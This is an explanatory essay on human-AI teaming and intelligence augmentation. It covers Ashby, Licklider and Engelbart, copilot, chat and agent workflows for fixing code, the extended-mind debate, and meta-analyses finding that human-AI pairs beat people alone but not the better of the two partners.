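# Human-AI Teaming as Intelligence Augmentation and the Question of Human Control

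## Origins of the idea and the systems in use today

Human-AI teaming is the practice of people and artificial intelligence systems working on the same task, such as a programmer working with a system that writes code or an illustrator with one that makes pictures. Its advocates often call it intelligence augmentation, meaning that a person performs better with the system than alone. They contrast it with automation, in which a machine takes over a task from a person entirely. The idea is about as old as the field of artificial intelligence. Two early papers, from 1956 and 1960, describe different versions of it, and current software includes recognisable descendants of both.

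### Ashby's amplifier

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) asked whether people of ordinary ability could build a machine that solves problems, mainly social and economic ones, beyond any human intellect. He thought looking for a genius would not help much, because testers had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. Breeding stronger slaves would never have taken the Romans past a similar limit on muscle power, which the steam engine later removed. Ashby reckoned that a
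 workman in his day controlled a thousand horsepower while supplying about a tenth of one horsepower himself. Amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would give the user an IQ of a million.

That figure is rhetorical, since multiplying IQ scores makes little sense, but the underlying argument is more careful. Ashby held that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities, and that producing the possibilities is the easy part. A child who doodles symbols for long enough will write cos²x + sin²x = 1. By Ashby's calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the same equation, in a suitable binary code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. Unlike the child and the air, the mathematician discards the wrong versions.

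Ashby rejected the objection that a machine can never do better than its designer because it can select only what it was built to select. He answered that a medieval engineer could have used the same reasoning to prove that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because the work happens in two stages. His muscles move the coal, and the burning coal then moves the wheels. Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil without the gardener having to pick out any of them.

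In another of Ashby's examples, a man chooses between two plumbers, Brown and Green, and picks Green. Choosing one item from N equally likely ones takes log₂N bits of selection, so his choice takes one bit. It leads his secretary to find Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits.

To use the machine Ashby proposed, a designer would state a condition that a solution must meet and couple the machine to the problem so that the combined system could come to rest only when the condition held. Until then, a random source would keep supplying changes. Ashby had already built a small device of this sort, the Homeostat, which altered its own connections until four needles stayed at their central positions. It drew on about 300,000 random combinations, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which would succeed.

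The method could solve a serious problem only if the search was short enough. With a thousand components that each have a hundred possible values, testing every combination takes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, and no machine is fast enough for that. If the components can be settled one at a time, the search takes 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial per second. Ashby believed that social and economic problems would often break up in this way, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

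Krippendorff, a later writer on cybernetics, described the human contribution to such an amplifier as choosing the criterion and building the machine. The person then waits for the result. The amplifier increases the amount of selection that one human choice brings about, but it doesn't necessarily improve the person's own grasp of the problem.

### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people and computers to work together much more closely. Using a computer at the time meant formulating a problem completely, spending a day with a programmer, and waiting perhaps a week for a long sheet of numbers. Licklider pointed out that a battle would be over before a commander working on that schedule had planned his second step. The delay also kept people from using computers early in their thinking, while they were still working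 out the question. He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other.

J. C. R. Licklider's evidence that a partnership between people and computers would help came from a log of his own working hours he kept in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of what he had regarded as thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He once compared six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

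Licklider acknowledged that he was both the only subject of his study and its observer. He hoped that his pattern was untypical but feared that it was not. His log shows how he spent his time. That working with a machine would improve thinking is an inference from it, though his remark about how he chose his problems gives that inference some support.

Licklider based a division of labour on the log. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the machine had no routine. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work that fills the time between decisions. They might also attempt some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but with "a clearly secondary status". Licklider did not expect the division to stay clear. If a person and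 a computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then proposes what the person was already inclined to do, an observer would struggle to say who contributed what.

Licklider listed language as one of the obstacles. People can give each other a goal without spelling out how to reach it. A traveler leaving Boston for Los Angeles, for example, does not usually specify the whole route in advance. Computers, however, had to be given every step in order. Licklider expected that they would in time devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, but in 1960 he could point only to demonstrations in principle.

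Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he presented symbiosis as the stage before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider inferred that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. That range makes the forecast hard to test, but the paper does show that a founder of the tradition expected humans to lead the joint work "at least in the early years", not necessarily permanently. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a fuller framework for the programme under the title of augmenting human intellect.

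### What a generative model does

Most of the systems people now work with are generative models, programs that produce new text, code, images or sound resembling their training material. The usual kind for text and code is the large language model. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numerical settings until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. Further training makes it better at following instructions. When a user supplies text, called a prompt, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can lead to different results. Many image generators instead start from random visual noise and remove it in steps, guided by a written description.

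Nothing in this loop compares the output with the facts. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned company that stores and manages shared code for programmers, therefore warns about hallucination in the *Application card* for its code suggestions. Hallucination is output that sounds plausible but is false or made up. In Ashby's terms, a language model is a much better source of candidates than a child's doodling because so many of its candidates are good, but the bad ones are harder for the person choosing among them to recognize.

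### One bug, three ways of working

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A customer whose basket comes to exactly £50 has to pay for delivery because the program tests whether the total is greater than 50 instead of at least 50. Fixing this takes one extra character. Nobody has noticed that the shop also never decided whether the £50 counts before or after a discount voucher.

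A programmer who uses a copilot makes the repair herself, while the system suggests pieces of it. She has read the complaint, found the right file and put her cursor on the faulty line. If she likes, she can state her intention in a comment such as "free delivery from 50 upwards". Her editor sends the surrounding code, with snippets from other open files, to a language model, and a correction of one or a few lines appears in dimmed type. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a page in the manual for the widely used editor Visual Studio Code, also describes suggestions for the next edit, which propose a change elsewhere based on what she has just changed. The same mistake might be in the code that tells customers how much more they need to spend. She can accept each suggestion, accept part of it, dismiss it or keep typing, and according to GitHub no code changes until she accepts.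 She has to think of the vouchers herself. GitHub cautions that such suggestions draw on the code at hand and may miss larger design problems.

She could also open a chat beside the code and describe the symptom. The reply might explain the likely cause and include a rewritten version of the whole function. She then asks about vouchers, and learns that the program subtracts them first, so a £55 basket with a £10 voucher falls below the threshold. She decides that such an order should qualify, asks for a new version and tidies up the result by hand. In this kind of conversation over a shared draft, she specifies the problem bit by bit, sees explanations and complete versions, and decides what to ask next, what to keep and when to stop. Writers who revise an essay with a chat system work in the same way, as do illustrators who refine a picture through successive instructions. This form is the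 closest of the three to what Licklider wanted because the exchange can change the question, as it did when her question about a bug led to a business decision about which orders should qualify.

Her corrected code still has to reach the version the shop runs. Programmers who share code rarely change it directly. She works on a branch, a separate line of development where her changes don't affect anyone else, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that the proposal brings together a description, the discussion, the history of the changes, the results of automated tests and the "diff", a display of which lines differ. Colleagues comment on particular lines, she revises, and somebody merges the change once the required reviews and tests are complete. The procedure is meant to catch mistakes before they reach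 everyone and to leave a record of what changed and why.

When she delegates the work, the pull request may be the first thing she sees. She writes an issue, an entry in the project's list of problems, stating that orders of exactly £50 are wrongly charged for delivery. She assigns it to an agent, an AI system that takes a goal and carries out many steps with tools before a person looks at the result. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists bug fixing among the tasks for one such system. (GitHub uses the Copilot name for both products, but the cloud agent is not a copilot in the sense of a helper inside someone's own work.) The agent searches the project's files, draws up a plan and changes the code on a branch while she does something else. It then opens a pull request and, according to GitHub, asks for her review when it has finished. She decides whether to merge the change, send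 it back or drop it. The agent may also have changed the voucher rule, and unless the description mentions this, she will find out only by looking for it in the diff.

The suppliers have put some checks around this last decision. Automated workflows attached to a project can have access to passwords and other secrets, so GitHub tells users to inspect an agent's changes before allowing those workflows to run, though a project can turn this step off. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the developer who asked for the agent's pull request cannot approve it, so a project that requires reviews needs a second person to review it. GitHub also lets the developer go back and forth with the agent before any pull request exists, which makes delegation more like a conversation.

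An issue is a goal in Licklider's sense, and the agent works out how to reach it. This partly departs from his division of labour, which left people to think of the procedures.

### Three questions

When the programmer delegates tasks instead of accepting suggestions, she makes fewer decisions, and each one covers more code. Clicking "merge" is a one-bit selection in Ashby's terms, but it can add hundreds of lines of code, which by his measure is large-scale amplification. Whether she is augmented depends on whether the fix is better, or arrives sooner, than the one she would have made alone. Comparing it with what the agent would have done without her can give a different result.

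The programmer now spends part of her afternoon reading code she did not write. Reading code draws on the same knowledge as writing it, but may not maintain that knowledge. Employers may also come to want different things from programmers.

It can be unclear who controls the result and who is responsible for it. Suppose the agent's change handles vouchers wrongly and the shop overcharges several thousand customers before anyone notices. The programmer wrote one accurate sentence about a different fault, and a colleague approved the diff after every test had passed. Neither of them chose the rule that caused the overcharging, but the customers will still want to know who made the mistake.

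## What counts as augmenting intelligence

### Engelbart's framework

Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), which presents the framework he developed at the Stanford Research Institute under a US Air Force contract, defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. This includes faster and better solutions, faster and better comprehension, and some grasp of situations that were previously too complex for the person. Engelbart had diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers in mind, and he excluded "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations".

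Engelbart thought most people were already heavily augmented. Someone with ordinary senses and an ordinary brain, but no acquaintance with cars or libraries, could not drive through traffic or request a book. He sorted what such a person lacks into four "augmentation means". Artefacts are physical objects for handling things or symbols. Language consists of the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. Methodology covers the procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work towards a goal. Training makes the person skilled enough with the other three to benefit from them. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole H-LAM/T system (a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained).

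Work in this system breaks down into smaller and smaller processes. To write a memo, someone plans it, develops the content, composes the text, produces a clean copy and distributes it. A person can do some of these steps in their head and a machine can do others unaided, but many steps involve both. Somebody has to decide which step comes next. Engelbart called this the executive capability, and he held that it contains all the system's methodology. A programmer who assigns a bug to an agent keeps only part of this capability, since the agent plans its own steps.

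To show how far the effects of one improvement can spread, Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a reading stylus that copies passages from old drafts. It would save some retyping, but he expected more benefit from the changes it would allow in how the writer works. When text is easy to rearrange, the writer can draft thoughts in any order, keep more elaborate files and follow more complicated trains of thought. These new habits may in turn draw on lower-level skills the writer had not been using. Engelbart therefore wanted researchers to experiment with entire ways of working, and proposed starting with computer programming.

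Chess offers some support for his emphasis on method. In freestyle tournaments, where people may play with computers, the winning teams had the best ways of working together but neither the strongest players nor the strongest machines, according to the review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*. Chess is a favourable case because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. The review cautions that applying the lesson elsewhere depends on how human and machine abilities fit together there.

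Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he did not plan to increase anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole H-LAM/T system. He compared that system with an unaided human. In his best-known illustration, an architect designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The clerk could not have designed the building itself, so the question of whether the architect was limiting its performance did not arise.

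### Four claims

Many current AI systems can finish a task without help, which makes that question hard to avoid. Let H be the score a person gets on some task alone, A the score the AI system gets alone, and T the score they get together. Two of the claims that people make with the word "augmentation" are then:

1. The person and the AI system together beat the person alone: T > H.
2. Together they beat whichever of the two does better alone: T > max(H, A).

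The first inequality is augmentation in the narrow sense. The second is synergy, which some researchers call complementarity.

Suppose the person scores 60, the AI system 80 and the pair 70. The AI system has augmented the person's performance by ten points, but the pair still scores ten points below the AI system alone, so an employer who cares only about the score would do better without the person. If the test consists of right-or-wrong questions, the pair would also average 70 by tossing a coin to choose between the person's answer and the system's, so augmentation doesn't guarantee that anyone exercised judgement.

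Synergy always implies augmentation, because beating the better of the two includes beating the person. A pair can show augmentation without synergy only when the AI system is better than the person. If the AI system had scored 50 in the example, the pair's 70 would have shown both. Engelbart's term "synergism", which he borrowed from biology, is stricter. It requires a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects, and on a test marked out of 100 no pair can score more than 140, the sum of 60 and 80.

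Both inequalities also need one agreed measure of performance. A pair that makes fewer mistakes but takes three times as long may be better or worse, depending on how serious a mistake is.

A third claim is that the person comes to understand more or can do more, including later, without the system. The score T can't establish this. A researcher would have to take the system away, set a fresh task and compare the person with someone who had spent the same time practising without it. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students helped by ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert. The ChatGPT group did noticeably less to monitor and direct their own thinking as they worked. Essay quality is therefore weak evidence of how much thinking the writer did.

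The fourth claim is that AI augments people's intelligence when it helps them achieve aims of their own that were previously out of reach. For example, a retired nurse who can't program might use an AI system to make an app that keeps track of her choir's sheet music. Test scores are a poor measure of this because the experimenter chooses the task in a test, whereas the nurse chooses her own project and decides when the result is good enough. The case for augmentation would be much weaker if the system had proposed the app and she had merely gone along. Engelbart expressed a similar idea when he wrote of comprehension that suits a person's "particular needs", as did Licklider when he reserved the setting of goals for people.

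### Five hard cases

A shopkeeper with a pocket calculator and a box of receipts works out her profit faster and more accurately than she could in her head, so the first claim holds. The second depends on what "the calculator alone" means. If nobody enters any numbers, the calculator produces nothing, and together they easily beat the better of the two alone. If somebody else has already entered the right numbers in the right order, the calculator is close to perfect, and her involvement could only introduce typing errors. Measuring a language model "alone" involves a similar choice, since a person has to write the prompt. As for the third claim, her arithmetic probably won't improve, though she may have more attention left to work out why profits are down.

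A navigation app gets a driver across an unfamiliar city sooner than guesswork would. If he follows every instruction, he adds nothing to the route. There is synergy only if he knows something the app doesn't, such as that a road is closed. On the third claim, he may even end up worse off. *Mindware*, an article on critical thinking in everyday life, cites a study of the negative effects of habitual GPS use. The fourth claim can still be true of him. If a poor sense of direction once kept him from visiting a friend in another city, he can now go, even if he would be lost without his phone.

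A manager might ask a capable assistant to analyze a new market and receive a better analysis than she could have written. The first claim is then true, but most people would say that she has good help rather than augmented intelligence. Anyone who thinks the first claim is enough for an AI system to count as augmenting intelligence should accept that the assistant does too. If the manager studies the analysis and learns to judge markets better, the third claim also becomes true. The fourth can be true even if she learns nothing, provided that expanding into the market was her plan and she couldn't have carried it out alone.

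The **worker who approves every output unread** is a harder case for the first claim. Suppose he answers customers' complaints, with the same scores as before. Since he changes nothing, the pair scores the same 80 as the AI system alone, twenty points above his own 60. He therefore counts as more augmented than a conscientious colleague who reads everything, makes some bad corrections and ends up at 70. There is no synergy, because the pair does no better than the AI system alone. He learns nothing and pursues no aim of his own, and the arrangement is automation with a formal human approval. People can fall into this habit without being lazy. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* points out that people may accept AI-generated text without checking it properly because it is fluent and seems plausible.

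The last case is a **person who gets a proof they cannot follow**. An engineer needs to know that a certain design can never overload, an AI system produces a proof, and a separate proof-checking program confirms each step. She can now build the design, so the first and fourth claims hold. She knows that the result is true but not why, which is a small gain on the third. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* draws a comparison with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who adopted strategies inspired by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Players can benefit from such strategies without fully understanding why they work. Carlsen uses them at the board with no machine, so he can do more without the system even where he doesn't understand more. The third claim therefore contains two, that the person understands more and that they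 can do more without the system, and the engineer has gained less on both than Carlsen has.

### The extended mind argument

In all five cases, the person with help outscores the person without it. Whether the achievement is also the person's own depends partly on what counts as part of the person. Engelbart credited the amplified intelligence to the whole system. Researchers on distributed cognition take a similar approach when they study how mental work is spread across people and artefacts. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts distributed cognition with the theory of the extended mind, which treats an outside resource, under certain conditions, as part of one individual's cognitive system.

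Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the theory its standard form in *The Extended Mind*. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their case into an argument about processing and a more contentious one about belief, and the division matters for AI.

The processing argument begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, whereas turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, before they have decided where to put it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that does the same rotation equally fast. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The argument runs as follows:

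1. If a process in the world would count as part of a person's thinking were it to happen in the head, then it is part of that person's thinking.
2. Some processes outside the head, such as turning the shape on the screen, meet this condition.
3. So some thinking takes place partly outside the head.

To make their argument about belief, Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, where he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

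1. Information in memory counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
2. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was there to guide her.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him.
4. The fact that one item is inside the skin and the other outside it doesn't, by itself, make a relevant difference.
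5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and the notebook holds part of that belief.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook, but not every book he might consult, as part of his mind. He always has the notebook with him, can easily get at its contents, automatically accepts what he reads there, and wrote each entry because he had accepted it earlier. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

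One objection to both arguments is that real mental abilities are portable, while a gadget comes and goes. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this objection but answer that what matters is whether the resource is generally there when the person needs it. Brains also fail at times, through sleep, drink or injury. Other critics, beginning with Adams and Aizawa, argue that an object may constantly affect someone's thinking without being part of it. The first premise of the processing argument is a reply of sorts, but a critic can reject it and insist that the implant and the button differ, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

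### From the notebook to the language model

A chat system fits the conditions less well than Otto's notebook does. It may be unavailable, and its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, which is like somebody rewriting the notebook. The bigger problem is that Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, whereas *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically accept a language model's output. A person who uses such a model well checks what it produces, so under the original conditions they have only consulted it.

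A defender of extension can reply that people don't trust their own memories blindly either. Someone who is bad with dates knows to look them up. It may be enough to know roughly what a source is good for, how far to rely on it and how to combine it with everything else one knows. This reply works well for the processing argument, which never required automatic acceptance. A person who does long multiplication on paper and then checks it has still been thinking with the paper. The reply works less well for belief. Otto had written the address in his notebook before he needed it, but a user can hardly already believe an answer that a model hasn't generated yet.

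Generative systems also do more than store things. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that the early examples of extended thinking mostly concerned memory, where it helps if the outside resource stays fixed and passive. But some defenders of extended thinking never required the external part to resemble the internal one. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark, who expected the two parts' contributions to be very different in nature yet "deeply integrated and complementary". The programmer's conversation about vouchers fits that description fairly well.

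Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) apply the theory to generative AI in *ChatGPT, extended*, asking whether a language model, rather than a person, can have an extended mind. They built a system called Digital Andy by connecting an OpenAI model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When a user asks a question, an application finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Under ordinary instructions and without the store, the model did not recognise Clark's term "wideware", but it explained the term correctly once it had the store.

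The model also answered some questions well without the store when the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, presumably because its training material had included his work. They concluded that this did not necessarily make the store redundant. If Inga looks up the address in a notebook, the notebook guides her even though she could have remembered it. Similarly, a programmer who lets a copilot write a function may still be thinking with it, even though she could have written the function herself.

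The paper nevertheless concludes that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system. Otto decides to open his notebook and acts on what he finds, whereas Digital Andy's application starts each search and collects each answer, and the model only receives what the application sends. The paper attributes this conclusion to Smart, its lead author, and notes that its authors disagree about how much the point matters. Systems in which the model initiates searches would largely avoid the problem. If the point is sound, it also applies to people. A programmer who opens a chat is in Otto's position, while a worker who clicks "approve" on whatever his employer's software shows him is closer to Digital Andy's.

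That worker also shows the theory's limits as an account of augmentation. He accepts everything automatically, so he meets that one condition better than a careful user does. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who has written down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to the wrong street, but on their view his mind extends into his notebook just as Otto's does.

Someone who wants to show that an extended mind is also an augmented one therefore needs the first claim too, that the extended person does better. The theory then lets them credit the improvement to the person, which the first claim alone does not let the manager do. Opponents of the theory can accept the first claim in full, since tools that people only consult also raise scores. Neither side needs synergy, because moving the boundary of the mind does not change H, A or T. Both sides can also make the fourth claim, because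 the nurse has her app whether or not the system was ever part of her mind.

Supporters and critics of the extended mind disagree about the third claim. Supporters can accept that a person understands or can do more *with* the system, but they would find testing that person without it as odd as testing Otto's memory without his notebook. Critics need the stronger claim that the person keeps the ability once the system is gone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers an intermediate idea, the "AI extender" of Hernández-Orallo and Vold, which doesn't require automatic acceptance. Its risks are that the user's ability may atrophy and that someone may manipulate the user through the system. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding around a person's reasoning, whoever disrupts it owes that person a justification. According to New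 Scientist, Clark doesn't regard extension as good or bad in itself, but he worries about what happens to people who depend on online services when the power fails.

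## What experiments find when people and AI work together

The first two of the four claims about augmentation, that a pair beats the person alone and that it achieves synergy, are the easiest to test. An experimenter scores the person, the AI system and the pair on a task and compares the averages. Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments. Some measure accuracy on bird photographs and others measure how long people take to finish a job, so combining their results requires a common unit.

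### The effect size g

Reviewers mostly use Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the ordinary spread of scores:

g = J × (average of the pairs − average of the comparison group) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. J is a correction factor slightly below 1, used because the raw ratio tends to be too large in small samples. With ten people in each group, J is about 0.96, and with a hundred it has almost no effect.

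Suppose people working alone score 60 on average, people with an AI system score 70, and the standard deviation is 20. Then g is about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the system does better than about 69 per cent of people without it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For errors or completion times, where lower is better, reviewers reverse the sign.

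Because g depends on the spread, the same ten-point gain gives a g of 1.0 in a group whose standard deviation is only 10. A large g therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large practical gain.

A meta-analysis averages the effects found in many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. It also reports a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that fit the data.

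### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers screened, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effект sizes. Few of the AI systems were generative. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the system gave its input and a person made the final decision.

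On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. They did not achieve synergy, which would mean outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone, because they did worse than whichever of the two was better (g = −0.23).

The averages combine two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI system, the pair did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the system was better, the pair did much worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). Experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong show both patterns with the same design and an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the system's help. They identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. The hotel pairs gained more over people alone, 14 points against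 9, but only the bird pairs achieved synergy, because the hotel pairs were still less accurate than the system alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the system. That would explain the bird result, but they did not test this hypothesis.

Results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27), and did better on average when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks, based on 34 effects, was not (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) made a stronger claim, describing collaborations on many creative tasks as often better than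 either partner working independently.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Most of those systems could only classify or predict, which left open whether generative AI would do better. The same three researchers took up that question in October 2026 in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. They included only peer-reviewed experiments in English in which people worked with a generative system. Unlike the earlier review, this one did not require studies to report how the AI system performed alone, and most studies did not report it.

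| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effects against people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| g against people alone (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects against the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| g against the better of the two (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

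The 2024 pattern has therefore held despite the change in technology. Human-AI pairs still beat people working alone by a medium-sized margin, but do worse than the better of the two partners would alone. These results don't establish that the shortfall has grown, because the two intervals overlap and the studies differ.

The negative figure also rests on far fewer experiments than the positive one. Its 171 effects come from 54 experiments, out of 451 in the whole review. In the rest, we can't tell whether the person was helping the system or holding it back. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI system alone on tasks it can obviously do alone, in which case the 54 experiments would be unrepresentative. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments may differ systematically from the others. When they removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

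In the comparison with people working alone, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The 2024 data showed the same sign of bias, so both averages may be somewhat too high.

#### How AI agents ran the review

AI agents did nearly all of the work. The researchers first assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then followed citations in both directions from the studies that qualified, until the collection reached 15,495 records. Another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the averages, standard deviations and participant counts. The process repeats on a schedule, so the public figures will change as new studies appear.

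After the initial search, the researchers themselves reviewed only 30 papers at each of three steps (screening, full-text review and extraction), which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, an agent from a different company's model family, re-examine 30 papers per step. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the full-text decisions, and the full-text disagreements arose where it could not obtain the paper. It found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. That is encouraging, but even with no errors found in a sample of 30, nearly a tenth of all papers could still contain errors. Two models from different companies may also make the same mistakes.

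Screening is perhaps the bigger worry. The agent discarded about 13,000 records based on their titles and abstracts, and a wrongly discarded study never reaches the later checks.

#### Which conditions mattered

AI help raised people's performance more when the system alone was stronger than the person alone, as one would expect, since there was more to gain. The systems' advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, while people and systems performed more alike on creative tasks. People also gained more when the system explained its output. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gained less than other participants.

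Only one of the main findings about conditions concerned synergy. When the person and the system divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks, the pairs did better relative to both people alone and the better of the two working alone. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 proposal to give each partner only the parts it was clearly better at. At that time, they had only four effects from three experiments, and the result was not significant.

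None of this shows that dividing the work *causes* better results. Experiments usually assign AI help at random, but researchers chose whether to divide the work. Those who did may also have recruited more skilled people or picked more suitable tasks. The review tested each condition separately, so it cannot separate these influences. It also did not correct for the number of conditions tested, which makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance. The link between divided work and synergy (p = 0.031) is more vulnerable to this problem than the others. Another reason for caution is that explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 data.

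### Feedback and learning

Perhaps the experiments gave people too little chance to learn how good the AI system was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 review to find out. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included outcome feedback, which showed participants the correct answer after each case.

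Synergy was somewhat higher with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but the evidence for this difference was weak. The data were only about 2.4 times as probable if feedback matters as if it doesn't.

The contrast was stronger in studies where the system explained its output. With explanations but no feedback, the pairs did clearly worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it was based on only 24 effects and its interval included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can learn from results whether the system is reliable. This is plausible, since a fluent explanation can mislead someone who never learns that the answer was wrong. But no study in the set varied only feedback, so this too is a comparison between different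 experiments.

If the explanation is right, many of the negative results come from people who had little practice working with the AI. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned over time to side with a better AI system only when they had informative signals about it.

Berger and colleagues also describe a method that needs no such learning, which is to combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. Citing Mark Steyvers and his co-authors, they describe synergy as well documented when this is done. For example, suppose a person's estimates of house prices are typically off by £10,000 and an AI system's by £8,000, neither is consistently too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two estimates is then typically off by about £6,400, because high and low errors partly cancel. If the person's typical error is £20,000, a plain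 average is off by £10,800, which is worse than the system alone. Giving the person's estimate about a seventh of the weight reduces the error to £7,400, which is better than either alone.

Averaging a person's estimate with the system's works only if the person makes theirs before seeing the system's, since otherwise both may share the same mistake. It also means the final decision comes from a formula instead of the person. And it requires answers that can be averaged, which rules out most programs and pictures.

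### Chess teams

Each experiment so far measures a human-AI pair at a single point in time. Chess has a longer record, covering the years when machines went from weaker than the best human players to far stronger.

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. A year later he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program during the game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) wrote that the aim was the highest level of chess ever played. Eight freestyle tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, open to people, programs and "centaurs", teams in which a person analyses with a program and makes the final choice. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently finished first, although the programs could already beat any human. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Garry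 Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov writes that the supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs running three computers won the tournament he was describing.

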